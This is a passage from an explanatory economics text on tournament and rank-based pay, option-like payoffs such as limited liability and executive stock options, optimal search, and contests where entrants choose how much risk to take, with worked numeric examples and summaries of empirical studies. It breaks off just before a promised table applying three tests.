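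Contest organizers can keep unequal contestants working by giving the weaker one a head start, or by holding separate contests for different levels of ability. Knoeber and Thurman found evidence that the companies that ran the chicken farmers' tournaments tried to handicap the farmers or avoid mixing those of unequal ability. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers don't sort themselves into separate contests when they know their own ability but firms don't. Everyone prefers the league with the best workers, because its prizes are higher by enough to make up for the stronger competition. Firms therefore have to rely on credentials and past performance to decide whom to let in.

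Rank pay can also lead workers to invest in extra quality that costs more than it is worth. If the gap in the example were 50% wider, at $2.66, both workers would invest 1.5. The extra half unit from each would be worth $0.50 but would cost $0.625, and each would still win only half the time. An employer who offered these prizes would lose workers to one with a smaller gap. In the model, competition among employers keeps investment at the efficient level. Nothing equivalent limits investment in a contest whose prizes come from elsewhere and whose entrants have no better alternative.

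Rank-based pay also doesn't always have to favor the very top. Drugov and Ryvkin's *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* examines how an organizer should divide a fixed budget among identical, risk-neutral contestants. If luck follows a bell curve, giving the whole budget to the winner draws the most effort. But when extreme luck is common enough, as it is under a power law, the best results lie far apart, and a little more effort seldom changes who comes first. Results are closer together lower down, so the best scheme gives equal prizes to everyone except the person who comes last.

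Lim, Ahearne and Ham ran sales contests among groups of 15 professional salespeople in a field experiment. Five prizes of $60 produced over 50% more sales than a single prize of $300. This fits the theory if luck in sales has a heavy tail, although the experiment did not measure luck directly. Salespeople who dislike risk might also respond better to several small prizes.

### When employers prefer rank

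Since the three schemes can lead to the same investment, the choice among them depends on what the simple model leaves out, such as how hard output is to measure. Ranking people is often easier than measuring what each produces, especially if only the top places matter. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984) observe in *Economic Contests* that the judge of an essay competition doesn't have to read the weaker entries very carefully. Lazear and Rosen use the same reasoning to explain why salespeople, whose output is easy to count, usually earn piece rates, while executives compete for promotion.

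Paying workers by rank protects them from luck that affects everyone equally. When a regional recession cuts all salespeople's sales by the same amount, it lowers their pay under a piece rate and makes a fixed standard harder to reach, but it leaves their ranking unchanged. In the example, the piece rate was the least risky scheme and the tournament the riskiest. If a common shock with a standard deviation of 1 is added to both workers' output, the standard deviation of pay rises from $0.50 to $1.12 under the piece rate but stays at $0.89 under the tournament.

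Green and Stokey (1983) generalized this argument in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*. In their model, a risk-neutral employer hires several risk-averse workers. Each worker's output depends on effort, individual luck and a shock common to all workers. The employer sees only the outputs, and chooses between a tournament and individual contracts that base each worker's pay on that worker's output alone.

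Without a common shock, individual contracts are better than tournaments. To prove this, Green and Stokey replace a tournament with a contract that gives a worker, at each level of output, the average satisfaction the tournament would have given at that output. The incentive to work is the same, but the worker no longer bears the risk of rivals' luck. Because workers dislike risk, Jensen's inequality implies that a guaranteed level of satisfaction costs the employer less to provide than an uncertain one with the same average.

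When the common shock is large enough, the tournament is better than individual contracts. A worker's output then reveals almost nothing about effort, and the best individual contract is a flat wage, which produces no effort. Steeper pay can't restore effort, because the satisfaction that money can give has an upper limit in the model. The tournament works as well as it would without the shock, which cancels out when workers are compared. The employer doesn't need to know how large the shock might be, because the best prizes don't depend on it.

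How well a tournament works also depends on the number of workers. In a small group, a worker's rank depends heavily on the luck of a few rivals, but in a very large group that luck averages out, and rank accurately measures how much the worker produced apart from the common shock. An employer who can't observe the shock then does nearly as well with a tournament as one who can observe it and adjusts pay for it.

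Lazear and Rosen found that some risk-averse workers prefer a tournament to a piece rate even without a common shock. In one of their calculations, workers did better in the tournament if they had a large income from other sources, and better under the piece rate if that income was small. This is consistent with Green and Stokey's result because they allowed individual contracts of any shape, whereas Lazear and Rosen compared the tournament only with linear piece rates. A tournament limits how much a worker can gain or lose through extreme luck, but a suitably shaped individual contract can do the same without making the worker's pay depend on a rival's luck.

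In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose their investment but not the spread of their output. This assumption matters when a contestant can take on a great deal of risk at no cost, although Lazear and Rosen remark that it makes no difference if workers are risk-neutral. They add that risk-averse workers who could choose the spread would tend to be too cautious. If one worker in the original example could raise the standard deviation of luck in their own output from 0.5 to 2, that worker could invest nothing and win 31% of the time against a rival who invests 1, keeping $0.67 on average instead of $0.50.

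## Payoffs that reward variance

In a contest for a fixed prize, a weak contestant can gamble because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly. An option-like payoff gives its holder the same protection without requiring a rival. How much the holder gains from a wider spread of results depends on how far the average result is from the level at which the payoff begins.

### The value of a wider spread

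Suppose a result X follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and pay in dollars is max(X − K, 0), the excess over a level K. Let

d = (μ − K)/σ,

which is the number of standard deviations by which the average exceeds the level. It is negative if the average falls short.

The result can be written as μ + σZ, where Z is a draw from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The holder gets paid when Z is above −d. This happens with probability Φ(d), the chance that such a draw falls below d, and pay is then (μ − K) + σZ. Averaging over all draws, with zero pay for the rest, gives

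E[max(X − K, 0)] = (μ − K)Φ(d) + σφ(d),

where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d.

Raising the mean by $1 adds $1 to the payoff when the result is above K and nothing otherwise, so the expected payoff rises by Φ(d). Raising the standard deviation by $1 adds Z dollars in the same cases, so the expected payoff rises by φ(d).

| d | Chance of a result above K | Value of one more unit of average | Value of one more unit of spread | Spread relative to average |
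|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | $0.023 | $0.054 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 50% | $0.50 | $0.40 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 97.7% | $0.98 | $0.054 | 0.06 |

In dollars, more spread is worth most when the average is right at the level, and it is worth the same at d = −2 as at d = 2. But a better average is worth over 40 times as much at d = 2 as at d = −2, because at d = 2 the holder nearly always collects it. Compared with the average, then, spread matters most when success is unlikely and hardly at all when success is nearly assured.

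For example, suppose the level is 100 and a worker's results average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. Expected pay is 8.5 cents. Raising the average to 81 increases it to 11 cents, while raising the standard deviation to 11 increases it to 15 cents. The worker would accept a somewhat lower average in return for a higher standard deviation, and would give up more the further the average is below the level. When the average is four standard deviations below the level (d = −4), a small increase in the standard deviation raises expected pay 4.2 times as much as an equal increase in the average.

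### When creditors bear the losses

Shareholders of a company with debts have an option-like payoff. If the company owes $100 million and its assets are worth $120 million, the shareholders keep $20 million. If the assets are worth less than $100 million, the creditors take them and the shareholders get nothing. Because of limited liability, the shareholders don't have to make up the difference.

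Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, valued risky debt by treating a company's shares as a call option on its assets, with the amount owed as the exercise price. The debt is worth the rest of the assets' value. In Mitchell's interview *A Model Mind* (2004), Merton explained that anyone who buys risky debt is both lending money and guaranteeing the value of the borrower's assets. A wider spread of possible asset values makes that guarantee more expensive to provide.

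The table applies the formula to a company that owes $100 million and can choose among three projects. It ignores interest.

| Project | Average value of assets | Standard deviation | Shareholders' average share | Creditors' average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $110 million | $10 million | $10.8 million | $99.2 million |
| Risky | $110 million | $30 million | $17.6 million | $92.4 million |
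| Risky and less valuable | $105 million | $30 million | $14.6 million | $90.4 million |

The shareholders prefer either risky project to the steady one. The last project is worth $5 million less overall, but the shareholders gain $3.8 million from it while the creditors lose $8.8 million. The shareholders would still prefer such a project if its average value were only $98 million, less than the company owes.

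Jensen and Meckling (1976) analyzed this conflict, which economists now call risk-shifting. In their example, an owner can choose between two projects with the same market value but different variances. The owner sells bonds by promising to take the safer project, then switches to the riskier one, which transfers wealth from the bondholders to the owner. They compare this to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own. They give this incentive as one reason no one would lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has invested only $10,000.

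Lenders who expect the switch pay less for the bonds, so the owner can't profit at their expense. If they expect the last project in the table, they will pay only $90.4 million. The owner then has that money plus shares worth $14.6 million, for a total of $105 million. That is $5 million less than if the owner could have made a binding promise to choose the steady project. Owners therefore have a reason to accept restrictions on how they use borrowed money.

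### When no one has to bear the losses

Under limited liability, shareholders' gains from higher variance come entirely at creditors' expense. By contrast, a company that can abandon a project can avoid the loss altogether.

Suppose that launching a product costs $100 million and brings in $90 million on average. A company that commits in advance loses $10 million on average. If a trial would reveal the revenue before the company decides, the company could launch only when doing so is profitable. That option is worth $0.8 million if the standard deviation of revenue is $10 million, and $7.6 million if it is $30 million. A $5 million trial is therefore worthwhile only for the more uncertain product. Greater uncertainty adds value here only because the company learns the revenue before it pays for the launch.

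Merton's Nobel lecture, reprinted in *The Derivatives Sourcebook* (Lim, Lo et al., 2005), describes how economists extended option pricing to many decisions of this kind, some outside finance.

### Searching for the best option

Someone who tries several options and uses only the best loses nothing from the bad ones except the cost of trying them. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) gives the example of a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one.

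Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha on its own has an expected present value of 55.5 after costs, and omega on its own has 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, faster and less risky.

Yet the department should develop omega first. If omega succeeds, the department can stop without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. This plan is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the department would still want to try omega if alpha saved only 55.

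Weitzman's general problem involves a set of closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known distribution of possible rewards. The searcher opens them one at a time, may stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found. Planning for every possible sequence of results would soon become unmanageable. Weitzman proved that the searcher needs only one number for each box, its reservation value z. If opening the box costs c and reveals the reward X at once, z is the solution to

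c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the expected value of an option on the reward with exercise price z. A searcher who already has a reward of z would gain exactly enough from opening the box, on average, to cover the cost. (If there is a delay, the equation also takes account of the interest lost by waiting.)

The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops once the best reward found exceeds the reservation value of every remaining box. In the example, the reservation value z is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha, so the searcher opens omega first.

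More spread raises z. Suppose that opening a box costs $2 and its reward follows a bell curve with an average of $50. If the standard deviation is $10, z is about $55, and if it is $20, z is about $68. Raising the average by $5 raises z by only $5, so the searcher should open a box with an average of $50 and a standard deviation of $20 before one with an average of $55 and a standard deviation of $10.

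z depends only on the upper part of the distribution. If alpha's worse outcome were a saving of 0 instead of 55, its reservation value would be the same, although the department would be worse off. For a box that costs c to open, contains a reward R with probability p and is otherwise empty, z = R − c/p. If opening a box costs $50, a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 50% chance of $200 both have an average net value of $50, but the first has a reservation value of $500 and the second $100.

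The best policy is still to stop once a reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are unlimited boxes that cost $2 each to open, and their rewards have a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $10. The searcher should accept the first reward above about $55. This takes about three boxes on average, and the average reward after search costs is $55. A searcher who held out for $70 would get about $74 but would open 44 boxes on average, spending $88 and losing $14 overall.

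A satisficer with the right threshold therefore does as well in this search as someone who maximizes net earnings. The difficulty is choosing the threshold, which depends on the cost of search. If each box cost 2 cents instead of $2, the threshold would rise to 75 and the search would take about 160 boxes on average. If the boxes differ, the threshold falls during the search because the searcher opens the most promising ones first.

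Weitzman acknowledged that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. If the research department had time to develop only one technology, it should choose alpha. The rule also assumes that the rewards are independent, that the searcher can return to an earlier find, and that the searcher isn't risk-averse. Olszewski and Weber, in *A More General Pandora Rule?*, point out that it doesn't cover searches whose payoff depends on everything found, not only the best find. According to *Whether or Not to Open Pandora's Box* (2018), both the order of search and the stopping point can change if the searcher can take a box without looking inside.

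### Why the holder may still avoid risk

A payoff that is worth more when results vary more doesn't necessarily make its holder take risks, because the holder may dislike the added uncertainty more than they value the higher average pay. Stephen Ross showed in 2004 that options can even make a manager more cautious.

Suppose a manager receives f(x) when the company's result is x, and gets satisfaction u(w) from wealth w. Whether the manager welcomes a small risk to the company's result depends on the sign of

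u′(f)f″ + u″(f)(f′)².

The first term is positive if pay is convex. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, call this the convexity effect. The second term is negative if the manager is risk-averse, and its size grows with the square of f′, the steepness of pay. This is the magnification effect, in which steeper pay makes the same change in the company's result cause a larger change in the manager's wealth. Ross proved that no pay schedule makes every possible manager more willing to take risks.

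A hypothetical manager has $10,000 of savings and 1,000 options to buy shares at $50, and their satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth. A safe plan would bring the share price to $60. A risky plan would bring it to $40 or $80 with equal chances. The options would pay $10,000 under the safe plan and $15,000 on average under the risky one, and the manager prefers the risky plan. With 10,000 options, the risky plan would pay $50,000 more on average, but the manager prefers the safe plan because too much of their wealth depends on the outcome.

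Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, found a similar effect in a model where a risk-averse manager can keep adjusting the risk of the assets. The manager's risk-taking grows without limit as the value of the assets approaches zero, because there is almost nothing left to lose. The manager's best strategy leaves the assets worth either far more or far less than the option's exercise price. In some situations, however, the manager takes less risk than when investing personal money, and granting more options leads the manager to reduce risk.

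These results apply to people who have much of their wealth at stake. A firm whose projects are each a small part of its business is more like the manager with 1,000 options.

### Evidence from executives' stock options

Comparing companies that grant many options with companies that grant few can't show whether options cause risk-taking. A board may grant options because it already plans risky projects. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, in *Yesterday's Heroes*, argue that riskier financial firms may also pay managers more because risk-averse managers want compensation for holding riskier shares. Researchers have therefore looked for changes in option pay with causes unrelated to the company's risk.

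Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012), in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking*, studied the effects of FAS 123R, an American accounting rule that from December 2005 required companies to record the fair value of stock options as an expense. Previously, companies did not have to record any expense for options whose exercise price equaled the current share price. After the change, options' share of chief executives' pay fell by about 17 percentage points. Pay became significantly less convex, but its sensitivity to the share price changed only modestly because companies granted more bonuses, restricted shares and long-term awards. Hayes and colleagues found little evidence that companies then took less risk. They concluded that favorable accounting had been an important reason for granting options, and that encouraging risk had generally not been a primary one.

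Shue and Townsend object that much of the replacement pay was option-like, since many of the new shares paid out only if performance exceeded a threshold. The rule also took effect for all companies at once, which left no comparison group. *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management*, a study of oil and gas firms, partly avoids the second problem. It compares firms that had paid their chief executives in options with similar firms that had not, or that had already chosen to record the expense. After the rule change, the first group hedged much more of its risk than the others. This suggests that options had been encouraging executives to leave risks unhedged, at least in that industry.

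Shue and Townsend's study covers large American companies from 1992 to 2010 and relies on the timing of option grants. Some companies grant options of the same total value each year for a cycle of about two years, then usually raise the amount. They predicted the start of each new cycle from the length of the company's previous one, so that a sudden wish for more risk could not affect the predicted date. The value of new options rose by about 15% more in the predicted years than in other years.

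Shue and Townsend also compared how risk responded to industry returns at companies that grant the same number of options each year and at companies that grant options of a fixed value. When share prices in an industry rise, fixed-number grants become more valuable, while fixed-value grants do not.

The two methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in the value of new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. When a predicted new cycle brought no increase in options, volatility did not rise significantly, which makes it less likely that something else about the start of a cycle caused the higher volatility.

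Nearly half of the increase in volatility came from additional borrowing, which makes a company's shares riskier even if its business stays the same. The effect on investment was small and statistically insignificant. Executives seem to have responded partly by changing how they financed their companies, which does not require better or bolder projects.

The effect was three to five times larger when the new options were a large share of an executive's total options than when they were a small share, as Shue and Townsend had expected from Ross's theory. In their sample, the convexity effect was stronger on average than the magnification effect, but it may not be for an executive who already has many options.

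Shareholders may also want to reward risk-taking only up to a point. Dittmann, Yu and Zhang (2017), in *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?*, worked out the best contract for a risk-averse chief executive who chooses both how hard to work and how much risk to take. The contract protects the executive from losses when results are bad, and pay is convex for middling results but concave for good ones. In data on 1,707 chief executives, this model explained actual contracts much better than one without risk-taking incentives.

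## Why contests reward risk-taking as well as effort

Unlike the workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, many real contestants choose the spread of their results as well as their effort. A fund manager can invest in three companies or three hundred, and an engineer can enter a proven design or an untested one. More erratic results can sometimes improve their chances of winning, even if those results are no better on average.

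### Against a single rival

Suppose two contestants' results follow independent bell curves with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The difference between their results then follows a bell curve with average μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Contestant 1 wins when the difference is positive, which has probability

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

More spread in either contestant's performance makes the denominator larger, which moves the fraction toward zero and the probability of winning toward one half. This helps the contestant with the lower average, hurts the one with the higher average, and has no effect if the averages are equal.

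For example, if a favorite averages 50 and an underdog 40, each with a standard deviation of 5, the underdog wins 8% of the time. If the underdog switches to a method with the same average but a standard deviation of 20, the chance of winning rises to 31%. To do as well with the old method, the underdog would have to raise the average to almost 47. If the new method averaged only 21, with the same standard deviation of 20, the underdog would still win 8% of the time.

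Being careful does little to protect the favorite. Removing all luck from the favorite's results would only reduce the underdog's chance of winning from 31.4% to 30.9%, because almost all the spread comes from the underdog. Copying the underdog's gamble works better when possible. If a leading fund buys the same shares as the fund behind it, both rise and fall together and the lead is safe.

Contestants act on where they think they stand, and they can be wrong. Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players*, show that people who overestimate their own ability may take less risk than realistic people, and may then work harder. Someone who wrongly believes they are ahead has the same reasons to play safe as a real favorite.

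### One prize and many contestants

A contestant gains nothing from more variable results against one equal rival, but can gain from them when many equals compete for one prize. In *Exploration and exploitation*, March (1991) asked what would make an organization more likely to finish first against N identical competitors. The table applies this setup to one contestant whose rivals' results all follow a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation.

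| Number of rivals | Same average and spread as the rivals | Average higher by one standard deviation | Standard deviation twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 76% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 34% | 24% |
| 99 | 1% | 8% | 11% |

With 99 rivals, doubling the spread of a contestant's results raises their chance of winning more than a large improvement in average quality does, because they have to beat the best of the others, whose result is usually far above average even when all the contestants are equally good. In a contest of ten equals, a contestant who doubled their standard deviation could let their average fall by 1.2 of the rivals' standard deviations and still win a tenth of the time.

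March found that as the number of rivals grows without limit, a contestant's average result becomes irrelevant to the chance of coming first. A wide spread of results helps contestants who want to come first but hurts those who only want to avoid coming last, because it also makes very bad results more likely. If results don't follow a bell curve, the chance of coming first in a large field depends mostly on the upper tail of the distribution, and the chance of coming last depends mostly on the lower tail.

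March concluded that learning can hurt a competitor when only first place counts. Experience and standard procedures usually make work both better and more reliable, but the loss of variance may lower the chance of winning more than the gain in quality raises it. He expected computerized analysis to improve the reliability of many decisions faster than their quality, which would help a firm avoid last place but might reduce its chance of first. For the same reason, several independent projects may be more likely to produce a winner than one coordinated project with a better average.

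March argued that if competitors can choose how much their results vary, the weaker ones will accept a lower average for a better chance of an exceptional result. The stronger ones then have to do the same, until ability and effort no longer matter. This happens only if contestants can make their results as variable as they like and very bad results carry no extra penalty.

The risk contestants take also depends on the share of them who win a prize. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler showed in 2004 that contestants limited to symmetric gambles take as much risk as they can if fewer than half of them win, and none if more than half do. For example, a contestant who only has to avoid finishing last of ten is safest with an ordinary result.

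### When risk replaces effort

In 2002 the economist Hans Hvide modeled a tournament like Lazear and Rosen's in which workers can also choose, at no cost, how much their output varies. In equilibrium, where no worker gains by changing only their own choices, they take as much risk and make as little effort as possible.

The earlier example shows why. Luck had a standard deviation of 0.5, the prizes were $1.89 and $0.11, and each worker invested 1. Suppose both workers can now raise the standard deviation of their luck to as much as 2, and each sees the other's choice before investing. If both choose 2, near ties become rare and each worker invests only 0.25. Each still wins half the time and collects $1 on average, but spends 3 cents instead of 50. When either worker takes more risk, both save money, so both choose the maximum. The employer then pays $2 in prizes for output worth $0.50.

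Widening the gap between the prizes to $7.09 would restore the investment of 1. But if spread has no upper limit, no gap is wide enough, because a worker could invest nothing, take an enormous gamble, and win almost half the time against any rival who does not do the same.

Hvide's remedy is to give the prize to the worker whose output is closer to a level that the employer sets in advance. Suppose the level is 1 and two workers both average 1, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other with 2. Under the usual rule, where the higher output wins, each would win half the time, but the steadier worker comes closer to the level 84% of the time. The level has to be somewhat above the output the employer wants, because a worker whose average is exactly at the level could let that average fall slightly with almost no loss in the chance of winning.

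The employer loses nothing by using this rule in Hvide's setting, because exceptional results there come only from exceptional luck. The rule would work poorly in a contest meant to find an exceptional design.

### Gambling with what one has produced

People in research contests and finance take large risks and also work hard, which is hard to explain if risk replaces effort. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) offer an explanation in *Choosing Your Own Luck*. In their model, each contestant chooses an effort x and can add any fair gamble, one that leaves average output at x, as long as output can't fall below zero.

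Contestants gamble with the effort they put in. A contestant with an effort of 1 could take an even chance of 0 or 2, or a one-in-ten chance of 10 and otherwise 0. A contestant who makes no effort can't gamble, because a fair gamble around zero would sometimes end below zero, which isn't possible.

Suppose there is a single prize. If the chance of winning were convex in output over some range, contestants could do better by gambling between the two ends of that range. They keep doing so until no such range is left. When each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, all n contestants make the same effort x, and someone with output y wins with probability

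y/(nx),

up to an output of nx, which is sure to win. With two contestants, this means that each one's output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2x.

An extra unit of effort therefore adds 1/(nx) to the chance of winning. If the prize is worth 1 and effort costs c(x), contestants choose the effort at which

x·c′(x) = 1/n.

For example, suppose two workers with the investment costs used above compete for a single prize of $2, and the only luck is the risk they choose to take. When both have invested x, the next unit of investment adds 1/x dollars to expected pay and costs x dollars, so each worker invests 1. This is the efficient amount, even though both workers gamble freely. A worker who invested half as much would win half as often, but in Hvide's model a worker who invests nothing can still win almost half the time.

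Two assumptions account for the difference. In an earlier draft, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022) point out that Hvide's model has no limit on how bad a result can be, so contestants can take large gambles without having produced anything to lose. Hvide's contestants also choose only the variance of their luck, whereas those in Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin's model can design a gamble of any shape. This freedom lets them make their chance of winning rise linearly with output, so more effort always helps.

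The floor suits contests in which the worst possible result is worthless work. Hvide's assumption fits better when someone who has hardly worked can submit a wild guess with a real chance of winning.

### How to divide the prize money

Kim and colleagues' main result is that giving the winner all the prize money maximizes expected effort, whether each additional unit of effort costs more or less than the last. They also prove this for costs that switch once between the two patterns, and conjecture that it holds in general.

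When each additional unit of output is harder to produce than the last, winner-take-all draws out as much effort as any division of the prize money can, but so does every other division that gives nothing to the person who comes last. This is because contestants adjust their gambles to the prizes until expected winnings again rise in a straight line with output, and the slope of that line depends only on the average prize and the average output. Winner-take-all still produces the widest spread of results.

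If each additional unit of effort is easier than the last, contestants don't gamble. They prefer to make a large effort on some occasions and a small one on others, and giving the whole prize to the winner draws more effort than any other way of dividing it.

These results are simpler than those for contests without a choice of risk. If output depends only on effort, and each additional unit of effort is harder than the last, winner-take-all draws the least effort of any division of the prize money. When contestants can't control their luck, Drugov and Ryvkin found that the best division depends on how heavy the tail of the luck distribution is.

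Whether gambling increases effort depends on the number of contestants. Gambling removes the wasteful variation in effort that an accurate ranking causes, but it also makes it easier to get by with less work. With a $1 prize and the investment costs above, gambling lowers average investment from 0.94 to 0.71 for two contestants and from 0.47 to 0.45 for five, but raises it from 0.26 to 0.32 for ten. The 2022 draft proves that gambling increases effort whenever there are enough contestants.

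The draft also covers a higher floor, which limits contestants to gambling with only part of what they have produced. With the right floor, an organizer can get as much effort as contestants are willing to make for the prize money, however that money is divided.

Winner-take-all can lose its advantage when adding risk is costly. If additional effort becomes more costly and contestants must also pay to add risk, winner-take-all draws the least effort because it leads them to spend the most on risk. If they must instead pay to reduce risk, as a factory does when it tries to eliminate errors, winner-take-all draws strictly more effort than the alternatives.

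An organizer may want the risk as well as the effort. In the example with a $2 prize, each worker's output averages 1, but the better of the two outputs averages 1.33. An organizer who uses only the best entry benefits from that difference. Kim and colleagues mention the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a railway offered £500 for the best locomotive and received a wide variety of designs. But an organizer who must use everyone's output, or who dislikes uncertainty, has a reason to share the prize money more widely.

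### Laboratory contests

Fang and colleagues tested how the division of prizes affects risk when contestants can't change their average result. They had 336 students at Wuhan University each play 20 rounds of one of seven kinds of contest. In every round, students distributed 100 markers over the scores from 0 to 50, and each marker gave a 1% chance of the score it was placed on. The average could not exceed 9. A computer then drew a score for each student and awarded the prizes by rank.

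Five of the contests had four contestants and the same total prize money.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

Students took more risk when more of the money went to the winner, as the theory predicts, but in the two most unequal contests they took less risk than it predicts. The differences between the second and third rows and between the last two rows were not statistically significant.

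The type of gamble students chose also changed with the prizes. With a single large prize, they tended to choose a small chance of a very high score. When only last place paid badly, they accepted a small chance of a very low score in return for a good chance of one slightly above average.

Adding rivals raised the standard deviation from 6.2, when two students competed for one large prize, to 9.2, when four did. According to the theory, merging three two-person contests into one contest with six students and three large prizes should also have increased the spread, but it did not.

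In this theory, making prizes more equal can increase risk-taking. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the organizer moves 0.75 from the top prize to the bottom one. The prizes are now closer together, but contestants take more risk because they have less to fear from coming last.

In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2017), participants could pay to increase their average result, its spread, or both. They invested substantially in spread, and a winner-take-all prize produced wide spreads and highly varied behavior. A scheme that punished only one loser produced high averages with little spread and was the most popular with participants. Organizers could influence both kinds of investment by choosing among schemes with three prize levels, but only imperfectly, because participants were slow to change their behavior.

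*On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (Nieken 2010) tested the mechanism behind Hvide's result more directly. Two players each chose between a low-variance and a high-variance distribution of luck, saw the overall risk, and then chose their effort. Players worked less when risk was high, so in theory both should choose high risk to save effort, but they did not learn to do so. This kind of tacit cooperation may therefore be less of a problem for employers than the theory suggests, at least when the contestants are new to the game.

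People can also take risks that do not help them. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took significantly less risk when there were fewer contestants or when they were not told what the winner of each round had chosen. Those who saw only the winners' choices saw the gambles that succeeded but not those that failed, and the previous winner's choice strongly influenced what rivals did next.

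### Trailing funds and ranked professionals

Mutual funds offer a test of the theory outside the laboratory. Top-ranked funds attract a disproportionate share of investors' new money, and funds charge fees in proportion to the money they manage. The manager of a fund that trails at midyear therefore has a reason to take more risk in the second half, while the manager of a leading fund has a reason to protect its position.

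In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported that, among 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991, those that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns more in the rest of the year than those that were ahead. But they estimated volatility from monthly returns, so they had only a few observations for each part of the year. When Jeffrey Busse repeated the comparison with daily returns in 2001, the pattern disappeared. He attributed the earlier finding to correlations between returns on successive days, which bias volatility estimates based on monthly data.

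A fund manager who trails may also fear being fired, which acts as an extra penalty for finishing last. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found in 2009 that trailing managers tended to reduce risk relative to leading ones when the danger of dismissal was high, and to increase it when that danger was low. An average over all years could therefore show little effect even if managers respond strongly to their incentives. Fang and colleagues also cite a study of 2000 to 2008, when new money became less concentrated in the top funds and funds took less risk. The theory predicts this drop in risk, although other developments in those years could have contributed to it.

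Professional soccer provides less support. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) studied pairs of teams that play each other twice, with the combined result deciding who advances. A team that is behind after the first game has little to lose in the second, but the paper found that such teams' additional risk-taking had a negligible effect.

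Rankings can affect risk-taking even when no money depends on them. In a study published in 2018, Michael Kirchler, Florian Lindner and Utz Weitzel ran investment experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. Some participants only saw their rank, while others were paid according to it. Professionals who were behind took more risk in both cases, but students did so only when rank affected their pay.

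## How to tell the three sources apart

An employer who sees risk-taking rewarded can't tell from that alone which kind of payoff is responsible. For example, suppose two hypothetical producers have results that follow bell curves. The steady one averages 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the bold one averages 98 with a standard deviation of 15.

### Two producers under six rules

The table shows each producer's average pay, or the chance of winning where there is one fixed prize.

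| Rule | Steady | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per unit | $100 | $98 |
| The square of the result, in dollars | $10,025 | $9,829 |
| A prize for reaching 90 | 98% | 70% |
| $1 for each unit above 110 | $0.04 | $1.80 |
| A prize for winning a duel between the two | 55% | 45% |
| One prize among ten, against nine steady rivals | 10% | 27% |

Pay per unit depends only on the average, so the steady producer earns $2 more.

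Squared pay rewards spread, but not enough here to make up for the bold producer's lower average. Average pay equals the square of the average result plus the square of the standard deviation. The bold producer loses $396 through the lower average and gains back $200 through the wider spread. The two would earn the same if the bold producer's standard deviation were about 20.5. A slightly steeper pay rule would also close the gap. The two are almost tied when pay is proportional to the cube of the result, and the bold producer earns nearly 4% more when it is proportional to the fourth power.

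A pass mark of 90 is below both producers' averages, so a wider spread mainly raises the chance of failing. Raising the mark helps the bold producer relative to the steady one. At 101 both pass 42% of the time, and at 110 the bold producer passes 21% of the time and the steady one 2%.

The gap is much wider when pay is the excess over 110. The bold producer exceeds 110 about nine times as often as the steady producer, and when each does, the average excess is 8.5 units for the bold producer and 1.9 for the steady one. Any result below 110 pays nothing, whether it is decent or terrible.

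The bold producer is a slight underdog in the duel, so a wider spread raises the chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 5, that producer would win 39% of the time instead of 45%.

To win against nine steady rivals, the bold producer must beat the best of their results, which averages 107. It does this nearly three times as often as a steady producer would, despite having the lowest average in the field. If all ten contestants became bold, each would again win a tenth of the time. Their average result would fall from 100 to 98, but the best of the ten would rise from about 108 to 121. Whether the change is good depends on whether anyone uses the other nine results.

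### Three tests

The bold producer comes out ahead under the excess rule, which ignores rivals, and in the ten-way contest, which depends on them. Three questions help to tell such cases apart:

- Does pay change if every competitor improves by the same amount?
- Does pay fall if the uncertain result gives way to its average?
- Do better results still earn more if the rivals vanish?

The next table applies them to the bold producer.

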